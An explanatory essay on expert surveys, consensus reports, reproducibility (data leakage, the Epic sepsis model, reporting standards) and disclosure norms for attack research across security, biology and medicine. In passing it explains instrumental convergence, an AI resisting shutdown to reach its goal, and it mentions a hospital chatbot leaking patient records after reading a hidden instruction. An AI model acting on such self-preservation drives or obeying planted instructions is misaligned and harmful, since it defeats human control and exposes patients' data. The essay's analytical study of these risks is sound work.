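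Respondents fell loosely into two camps, those who see future AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people may not be able to control. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so many of those who thought the risks were overstated still took them seriously.

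Field also tested whether they knew the vocabulary of AI safety. *Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. An AI system told to cure a disease, for example, can't do so if someone switches it off, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. This is one of the main arguments for expecting trouble from advanced AI, but 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.)

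People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. However, the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Psychiatrists face the same difficulty when they ask whether chatbots cause delusions or attract people who are becoming ill.

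The safety researchers alone could explain much of the correlation. Most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, and people who join it are likely to be both worried and well read. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. Every average that Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven. A few people at one extreme can produce a weak correlation in a sample of a hundred, even if familiarity makes no difference to anyone else.

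Only 37% of respondents knew more than the name of instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some of those who agreed had evidently met the argument under another name or worked it out for themselves.

Field ran a small experiment that bears on whether ignorance causes scepticism. He randomly assigned each person to read one of three warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article as a control. If ignorance caused scepticism, the warnings should have reduced it. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the follow-up questions, or about 22 for each text. A fairer test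 would offer a full course on AI safety to researchers chosen at random and survey them all a year later. Until someone does that, the idea that concern leads people to the literature is at least as plausible as Field's explanation.

### Different experts, different questions

These surveys can't be combined to compare the three communities. Williams and colleagues asked biologists and biosecurity specialists about an epidemic. About a quarter of their experts had studied medicine, but the published summaries don't report their answers separately. Field asked AI researchers whether advanced systems would resist control. Any difference in how worried the biologists and AI researchers sound could be due to the questions. A useful comparison would put the same questions to practising physicians, laboratory biologists and AI researchers. Some questions would have answers due within months, like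 the one Active Site's trial provided, so that readers could see whose judgement had been good.

Experts are scarce and expensive, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants were keen to find out whether language models could stand in for them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found a mean estimate of 10.2% across 241 models, with 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human experts' estimates don't converge. Of the 241 models, 221 usually named loss of control as the main cause. This agreement is weaker evidence than 241 independent judgements would be, because the models learn from much of the same text, including many articles that give a figure of about 10%.

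### Two consensus reports

For a consensus report, a group of experts reads the research and agrees on a text, usually without giving probabilities. Two recent examples cover AI and biology. The US National Academies, a private institution that advises the country on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) continued a series that governments began after a summit in 2023.

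| | National Academies, March 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Committee of 12, mostly from biology and computing | More than 30 writers, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio |
| Organisers | US Department of Defense paid for the study | UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila ran the secretariat |
| Subject | AI tools trained on biological data | General-purpose AI, including chatbots and some biological tools |
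| Reviewers | Nine named experts, whose comments are confidential | Nominees of more than 30 countries and organisations, senior researchers, companies and civil society |
| Policy recommendations | Yes | No |
| Can AI design a virus? | No available tool can design one from scratch | Researchers have used AI to design one that infects bacteria |

The National Academies committee held three public meetings and heard from scientists including Sean Ekins, whose company's model had proposed the 40,000 toxic molecules. The committee concluded that AI tools could already redesign toxins, though the resulting harm would probably be only local. It considered the tools much less able to make an existing pathogen more dangerous, because biologists lack the data to train them for this. It also concluded that no available tool could design a new virus, and it knew of no dataset that could be used to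 train one to do so.

The preprint on 16 working bacteriophages came six months later. The data turned out to be good enough, at least for viruses that infect bacteria, though the committee could reply that these phages resembled known viruses too closely to count as designs from scratch, and that none infects people. The committee had expert advice from Brian Hie, a senior author of the bacteriophage study, who wrote its background paper on AI models. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, still presented the committee's conclusion as current in February 2026. Readers may go on repeating a consensus report after the science has changed because it carries more authority than a single paper.

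Much of the apparent conflict between the two reports comes from their scope. The National Academies left out general chatbots, used no classified information and said that their report was "not intended to be a threat assessment", so it should not be cited as proof that chatbots pose little biological danger. Bengio and colleagues did cover chatbots and found that models could give detailed help relevant to weapons. But they also found substantial uncertainty about how much this raised the risk, since an attacker still needs materials and equipment. They considered only research published before December 2025, so they missed *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on Active Site's trial, which came out in the same month as their report.

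The two groups also handled disagreement differently. A National Academies report represents the institution's position, and outsiders can't see which points the members argued over. Bengio has final responsibility for the international report, which does not claim to give every contributor's view. On loss of control, it says that some experts find catastrophe implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, and it attributes the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. This describes what experts believe more accurately, though it is less useful to a minister who wants one answer.

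Medicine has had a similar argument about whether "evidence-based" guidelines are better than "consensus-based" ones. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, call the distinction misguided because a panel must agree on what the evidence means in either case. The more important difference is whether readers can see the evidence behind the agreement. Both of these long reports cite their evidence, but shorter statements often reach the public without it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) quotes an international expert consensus that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, while the Congressional Research Service quotes the Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna, who said in June 2026 that she was not seeing chatbots produce brand-new ideas in biology. A clinician would class both statements as opinion when they are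 quoted without supporting evidence.

The National Academies committee proposed an "if-then" strategy for deciding when a new assessment is needed, in which officials watch for particular datasets and abilities and act when one appears. For example, if an AI model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials should assess the risk of weapons. Most of the bacteriophage genomes failed, so officials could still disagree about whether AI can do this "predictably".

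## Repeating and checking results

Experts who write a consensus report rely mostly on other people's studies. One way to judge such a study is to see whether someone else gets the same result. Researchers in medicine, biology and machine learning all call this reproducibility, but they mean different things by it.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

When machine learning researchers say a result can be repeated, they usually mean that another person can run the original code on the original data and get the same numbers. Biologists mean that another laboratory can follow the same method, with its own staff and materials, and see the same effect. Clinicians judging a prediction model want external validation, in which researchers test the same model on different patients.

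| Check | What stays the same | What changes | Who usually means this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Code and data | Who runs it | Machine learning researchers |
| Repeating the experiment | Method | Laboratory, staff and materials | Biologists |
| External validation | Model | Patients, place or time | Clinicians |

Rerunning the code can expose a number that someone miscopied or made up, but a mistake in the code will produce the same wrong answer every time. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would therefore also call a result irreproducible if an error in the analysis changes or challenges the findings. They keep a running list of failed results in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

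Repeating an experiment in a second laboratory can reveal that an effect depended on one team's materials or habits. This takes far more work than rerunning code, since anyone checking the 16 AI-designed bacteriophages would have to make the DNA and grow the viruses. A failure to reproduce the result is also hard to interpret, because the original may have been wrong or the second team may have lacked knowledge that the first team never wrote down.

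### Rerunning a test on a closed model

Machine learning conferences have done a lot to make reruns possible. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), the checklist NeurIPS introduced in 2019 raised expectations about sharing code and data, and other leading conferences adopted it.

The checklist is much less useful for a closed model, which runs only on its owner's computers. A researcher who tests one can publish all their code, but that code only sends questions to the company and collects the answers. The same code may produce a different score after the company updates the model, and nobody can run the test again once the company withdraws it.

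*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies in the field of radiology*, a 2026 review, points out that a language model can respond differently to the same input because it picks each piece of text partly at random. Anyone repeating a test therefore needs to know the settings that control this randomness, as well as the model's version and the wording of the instructions.

Published results usually omit some of the settings needed to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one such setting. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers none. Contributors may have dropped some settings when copying results into the shared database, but readers who rely on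 the database still can't repeat the tests.

Independent results are rare too. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold about half the time. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether the organisations ran different tests or one of them made a mistake.

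### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model gets information during development or testing that it would not have in real use. Suppose a team has several photographs of each patient's moles and divides the photographs at random between a training set and a test set. Of the 100 test photographs, 40 show patients who also appear in the training set. The model recognises their skin and gets all 40 right. It gets 42 of the other 60 right, or 70%. The team reports an accuracy of 82%, but at a new clinic, where all the patients are new to the model, it will be right about 70% of the time. The team could have avoided this by keeping all of each patient's photographs in the same set.

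Rerunning the team's code would give 82% again. Testing the model on new patients would reveal the problem.

Leakage can also occur when a model uses information that stands in for the answer, or when researchers test it on people unlike those their claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers.

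This counts only known cases, so it can't show how common leakage is. One review of legal research supplied 156 of the 648 papers. The share of papers affected also varies between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to 39 of 50 in one of radiology. Medical fields make up most of the list, but in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect this is because medical researchers check one another's work more carefully. They think the true total is far higher.

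Leakage can change a study's conclusion as well as its numbers. Several political science papers had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the code behind four of them and found leakage in every one, which nobody could have detected just by reading the papers. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

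Contamination, in which a model has trained on the questions used to test it, is another form of leakage. It makes a medical chatbot look more useful than it is, but leaked questions from a virology benchmark could make a model look more dangerous than it is. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index of company transparency in which no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

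### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model from Epic, an American company that sells medical records software, that warned doctors which patients were likely to develop sepsis. In its information sheet, Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This means that, given one random patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the patient with sepsis a higher score 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

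In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its area under the curve was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

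Epic and the Michigan team got different results because they disagreed about what the model was supposed to predict, not because Epic had miscalculated. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used hospital bills to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Rerunning Epic's analysis would therefore probably have confirmed Epic's figure.

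A later University of Michigan study of 77,000 patients measured how much the timing of predictions mattered. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs that doctors were already worried. This would be leakage, because an alert prompted by a doctor's suspicion gives the doctor no new information.

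Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022 that used an international definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, so the study can't have been the original reason for the overhaul.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. When the team set the alert level to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved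 lives.

The new version did worst at Michigan, where the 2021 study took place. Wong, Currey and colleagues think sepsis is harder to predict at specialist hospitals, whose patients have more complicated illnesses. A test at one hospital can therefore underestimate, as well as overestimate, how well a model works elsewhere.

All four health systems had also adjusted the new version to their own past patients before the test. Cabitza and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires independent data collected under different conditions. By that standard, these results are little evidence of how the model would perform at a fifth hospital that had not adjusted it. They are more useful to a hospital that plans to make the same adjustment, though it would still need to check the adjusted model. In August 2025, three years after the new version came out, more than 100 organisations were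 still using the old one.

### Reporting guidelines in medicine

Medicine makes studies easier to check mainly through preregistration and reporting guidelines. Preregistration lets readers compare what researchers planned with what they reported, and it leaves a record of trials whose results never appear. A reporting guideline is an agreed list of what a paper must state.

CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, had 37 items in its 2010 version. CONSORT-AI added 14 more in 2020, including which version of the AI the researchers used and how they handled poor-quality data. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, covers prediction models, and the 2026 sepsis study followed it. Newer guidelines for language models include TRIPOD-LLM, for studies that build or evaluate such models, and CHART, for studies of chatbots that give health advice.

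*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, found no study that described its model in enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiment. Researchers can fix much of this with little effort. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, a 2026 study of questions about visual problems, followed CHART and recorded each model's identifier, how the team accessed it, the date and the prompting strategy.

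Two reviews checked how well trials of medical AI follow CONSORT-AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials and found that the typical trial complied with 90% of the items. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI for Medical Use* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of generative AI trials, nearly all of which tested language models.

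| Item | Martindale and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the AI | 20% | 23% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |
| Analysis of the AI's errors | 77% | 36.5% |
| Handling of poor-quality input | 63% | 0% |

The last two rows don't show that reporting got worse. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial, while Ko and colleagues left such trials out and gave credit only if a report answered every part of the item. Some items also don't suit chatbots. A blurred X-ray is clearly poor-quality input, but it's harder to define poor-quality input when a patient can type anything.

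The first row is more worrying, because nobody can repeat a trial without the version number, which takes only one line to report. Ko and colleagues add that CONSORT-AI omits other details needed to repeat a chatbot trial, such as the standing instructions the developer or researcher gives the model. A trial could therefore meet every CONSORT-AI item and still be impossible to repeat.

### Independent checks of safety claims

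Navaie argues that safety claims need stricter norms than capability claims. Researchers can prove that a model is able to solve a problem by showing it do so, but to prove that it will never do a dangerous thing, they have to rule out failures that nobody has seen yet, and a mistake may be impossible to reverse. He therefore wants stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe, and at least one independent team to try to disprove any major safety claim.

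To see how far current research is from this, he checked ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals compatible with human values. Nine discussed their limitations properly, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited independent verification of its main claim, such as a replication, an outside audit or a test by an external team trying to make the system fail.

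The 95% interval for that last result runs from 0 to 27.8%. When a researcher finds no cases among *n* papers, the upper limit by the method Navaie used is

upper limit = 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

With a sample of ten papers, the true share citing independent verification could be more than a quarter. Navaie plans a full study of at least 30 papers, and if none of 30 cited independent verification, the upper limit would fall to about 11%. Only Navaie classified the ten papers, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. He accepts both limitations and calls the figures indicative.

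Navaie's measure also misses replications that begin after a paper comes out, as they usually do. Active Site's paper, for example, could not have cited the reanalysis of its data, which appeared nine months later. Navaie's result is reasonable evidence that alignment researchers rarely arrange an outside check before publishing. Searching for later papers that tried to repeat their work would better test whether anyone checks it at all.

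Vishwarupe and colleagues make a broader complaint that the AI safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. They call this an "evidential inversion". Anyone can rerun an ordinary image recognition test, but a company may say that testers found no dangerous uplift and not disclose the test protocol or the threshold. The researchers want NeurIPS to require authors to either publish the evidence for such claims or show it to reviewers in confidence. Authors who can do neither could still describe their work, but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

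That rule would stop a paper from gaining the authority of peer review without evidence that anyone had checked its results. But companies usually use their own reports to announce that a model is safe, and no conference reviews those reports.

### STREAM and the companies' reports

STREAM is a proposed standard for those company reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*) developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. A report should, for instance, explain which threat model a test relates to, give a sample question, identify the exact AI model tested, and state what result would count against the company's conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute,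 and publish that body's statement.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. For each benchmark, they gave full or partial credit on each criterion.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met on its best-reported benchmark |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
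| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or a concrete result that would have proved the company wrong. The companies could improve their reports by copying one another. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

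Missing details can hide a real change in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the VCT, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format with one right answer per question. In the harder format that SecureBio later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but readers would have needed to know how much the format mattered.

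All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison is a baseline and doesn't show whether companies comply now. Reed and colleagues had all helped write the standard they applied, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so the average report at the time was probably worse.

Governments have begun to give similar advice. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) and AI safety bodies from several other countries tell evaluators to document their methods, identify the system they tested and report uncertainty.

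### Better studies or better descriptions?

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. They cite CONSORT as a model, so medicine's experience with it is a guide to what STREAM might achieve.

Guidelines seem to improve descriptions. In Martindale and colleagues' review, trials that said they had used CONSORT-AI typically complied with 96% of the items, compared with 84% for trials that mentioned no guideline. Trials in journals that required the older CONSORT also complied with more items than the rest, at 92% compared with 82%. But the guidelines may not explain all of the difference, because careful researchers may be more likely both to use a guideline and to write a full report. Ko and colleagues found major technical gaps even in reports that cited CONSORT-AI.

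There is much less evidence that guidelines improve the studies themselves. Of the same 65 trials with 90% compliance, 60% took place at a single centre and only two were double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the AI. A team can satisfy CONSORT's item on blinding by stating that it blinded nobody, and the item on the AI's errors by explaining why it did not analyse them. Ko and colleagues did not assess whether the trials they reviewed were biased, so their review can't show whether the better-reported trials were better trials.

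A guideline could still change how researchers work if they read it early enough. A team that knows it must report the model's version will write it down on the first day. Medicine has a separate guideline, SPIRIT, for the plans researchers write before a trial starts, when they can still fix a weak design. A funder could test whether reading a guideline early helps by randomly assigning research teams to plan their studies with or without one. Reviewers who don't know which teams used the guideline would then judge the designs.

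A full description also makes a weak study easier to spot. If Epic's customers had known how the company defined and timed sepsis, some might have questioned the accuracy figure before installing the model. But they would still have had to test it on their own patients to learn how many cases it missed. A company that followed STREAM fully would likewise give readers better reasons to trust or doubt its results, but someone outside the company would still have to repeat the tests.

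## Publishing attack methods: openness, delay and restricted access

Anyone who wants to repeat a test needs a full description of it, but if the test was an attack, a criminal can use the same description to carry it out. Researchers who find a way to break or misuse a system therefore have to decide how much to publish, when to publish it, and who may see the rest. Computer security, biology and medicine each had practices for deciding this before chatbots existed, and machine learning researchers took theirs mostly from computer security.

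### Tell the vendor, wait, publish

In the late 1980s and 1990s, people who found flaws in software often shared them through email lists and online magazines. Some practised full disclosure, publishing everything about an attack immediately. Hall and colleagues explain that this worried many people, because criminals could use the attack before anyone had a defence. Researchers now usually practise coordinated disclosure, first telling those who can fix the flaw and then publishing it after an agreed delay. Many companies have staff to handle such reports, and some pay for them through "bug bounty" programmes.

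The delay is often 90 days, a standard that Google's Project Zero helped set. The team looks for flaws in widely used software. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If criminals are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days. Without a deadline, a company might keep a flaw secret for years to avoid the cost of fixing it.

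An example with invented numbers shows what the delay achieves. Suppose a few criminals have found a flaw in software that many hospitals use, and they exploit it twice a month. If nobody reports the flaw, it survives for two years and allows 48 attacks. If a researcher publishes it at once, attacks rise to 20 a month, but the vendor rushes out a fix within a month, so there are 20 in total. If the researcher tells the vendor privately and the vendor takes three months to fix it, there are six attacks before the fix, plus perhaps a few on hospitals that are slow to install it.

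Immediate publication does less harm than secrecy if

*b* × *F* < *a* × *S*

where *a* is the number of attacks a month while the flaw is secret, *S* is how many months it would survive in secret, *b* is the number of attacks a month after publication, and *F* is how many months the fix then takes. If the criminals hadn't found the flaw, *a* would be zero until they did, and secrecy would look much better. If nobody could fix it, *F* would be as long as *S*, and publication would only add attacks.

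### When publication helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, consider, for science in general, whether a publication would help attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from research they would have done themselves, and nothing from research they can't understand or use. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it.

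How many people a publication helps depends on what the researchers release. The central idea of a machine learning paper mainly helps other experts. Working code helps people with less skill, and a trained model's weights help people who can't afford to train one.

Defenders gain from publication if they didn't already know about the problem, an effective solution exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it without great expense. Software usually meets these conditions, but door locks do not. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and apartment buildings. He acknowledged that there was no simple, completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for following the habits of computer security, where fixes can be distributed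 over the internet.

The table applies these questions to three cases. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss two of them, software and pathogens. The middle column extends their reasoning to a flaw in a chatbot.

| | Bug in hospital software | Weakness in a released AI model | Method for making a virus more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Often, because anyone can experiment on a chatbot | Rarely, without training and a laboratory |
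| Can anyone fix it? | Usually, within weeks | Partly, by blocking the known versions of an attack | Perhaps, with a vaccine that may take years |
| Would the fix reach everyone? | Mostly, through automatic updates | Yes if the model runs on its owner's computers, no for downloaded copies | Slowly, one person at a time |
| Effect of publishing | Helps defenders, after a short delay | Depends on how people use the model | Usually helps attackers more |

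Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are harder to change than code. In one early case, criminals phoned a company using an artificial copy of its chief executive's voice. Recognising people by voice is too useful to give up, and software to detect fake voices would have to listen to ordinary calls and would raise false alarms.

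They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will do so soon. They say a researcher should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for a conference or funder that can set a rule for many people, but it is less persuasive to a single researcher who knows a rival will publish next month, since waiting alone would prevent almost nothing. Their analysis deliberately leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as faster progress, so even a clear harm to security would not settle whether to publish.

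### Openness as a virtue or a danger

Jeff Kaufman is a software engineer who moved into biosecurity. His *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023) lists habits that are good in computer security but bad in biosecurity. People in computer security write detailed posts to teach others how to find flaws. They try to break any new system they meet, and publish tools that break systems automatically. When told they don't need to know something, they try to find out. A newcomer with these habits may find it strange, or even suspicious, that biosecurity specialists discourage people from looking for vulnerabilities and keep quiet about the ones they find.

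Kaufman attributes the difference to what happens after a flaw is discovered. A software company can repair its product and users can protect themselves fairly easily, "but with biology there is no vendor". A specific fix may take years, and a general one may be impossible. He imagines a world of driverless cars and robot surgeons in which computer security never developed and nobody remembers how the old software works. Publishing every flaw there would be a disaster, he argues, even though the practice has worked well in our world.

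He had worked in biosecurity for only about a year, and the norms he describes are mainly those of people connected with effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to preventing catastrophes. Much of biology has an older culture that he considers even more open than that of computer security. It developed when the main threats were natural, rather than people who might misuse published research. Many of the arguments over publication are therefore between biologists.

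Hall and colleagues defend the computer security view in a paper that asks what AI researchers can learn from it. They trace the view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security specialists use "security by obscurity" as an insult for a system that depends on hiding its design. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy, because others can still find a hidden flaw and the system's owner has less reason to repair it.

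The argument against obscurity is strongest for something people can rebuild. A person's susceptibility to a virus also exists whether or not anyone publishes it, but engineers can't redesign the immune system. The nearest thing to a repair is a vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that there is still none for HIV. Hall and colleagues don't really contradict Kaufman here, because they say their principles don't require disclosing every detail, and they support a delay before publication.

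### Biology: the bird flu papers

The best-known dispute over publication in biology began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which react to flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passed from one person to another.

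In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials could use those details to watch for the same changes in wild birds. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

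The board had also wanted a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, but none existed, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could create one quickly enough. That left a choice between publishing the papers in full and withholding the details from almost everyone. In March the board considered revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

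Intervening after a paper was finished had worked poorly, because the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference before the board made its recommendation. American rules therefore concentrated on earlier stages. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for dual-use research among the projects they funded, and a 2014 policy added duties for universities. A 2017 policy covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and the government combined and expanded these rules in 2024.

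### American policy in 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced all four policies with a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this as work that has one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, and that could have serious consequences for society. Those consequences can include an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. If a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH, the main US funder of medical research, calls the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

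The policy is much less strict about publication. Authors must describe the precautions they took if a journal asks. Journals "should consider" setting up procedures for papers on potentially dangerous work, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. An editor who received the bird flu papers today would still have to decide what to do with them, although the US government would be less likely to have paid for the experiments.

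The policy also treats computer work differently from laboratory work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy does not ban AI in hazardous biology. Purely computational research is allowed, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on an official list. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the agent with federal money. This matches most biologists' view that a design is not yet a danger. But a scientist can post a design online, and the policy leaves that risk to a group of officials who will monitor developments in AI.

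Scientists disagreed about the new rules. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would confuse people about what the government would fund. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the banned categories were so broad that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the country should pay for safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on research into treating disease.

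### Medicine: the patient who already has the device

Medical devices have vendors, so doctors and regulators can use coordinated disclosure. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA asks a manufacturer that learns of a dangerous security flaw to tell its customers within 30 days and distribute a fix within 60. Since 2023, companies seeking approval for internet-connected devices have also needed a plan for handling reports of flaws.

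However, updating a device inside a patient is riskier than updating a laptop. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in pacemakers and, without first telling the manufacturer, took them to an investment firm that was betting against the manufacturer's shares. The following year the manufacturer's new owner released a fix for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, which patients had to visit a clinic to get. The FDA warned that about 0.003% of updates might make a pacemaker stop working completely, or about 14 pacemakers if everyone had the update. No one was known to have been hurt through the flaws, so patients and their doctors had to decide whether the fix was worth the risk.

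They could not have made that decision without knowing about the flaw. Doctors have a duty to tell patients about the risks of a treatment, and a patient with a faulty pacemaker has a stronger claim to be told about the flaw than the average user of a faulty web browser. In the United States, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor. A clinician may therefore object to a 90-day silence that a security researcher would consider responsible.

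The hospital chatbot that reveals records when it reads a hidden instruction falls between these cases. A researcher who discovers the weakness would normally tell the company that supplies the model. But the hospital needs a warning too, because it could protect its patients the same day by stopping the chatbot from reading referral letters. American privacy law would require the hospital to notify patients within 60 days of discovering that someone had taken their records, but would not normally require notice of a weakness that nobody had exploited. Telling the hospital privately, without publishing the wording of the attack, would serve both fields' aims.

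### GPT-2 and the borrowed argument

Machine learning's first big argument about withholding research began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It described its plan for a "staged release" as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. OpenAI published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

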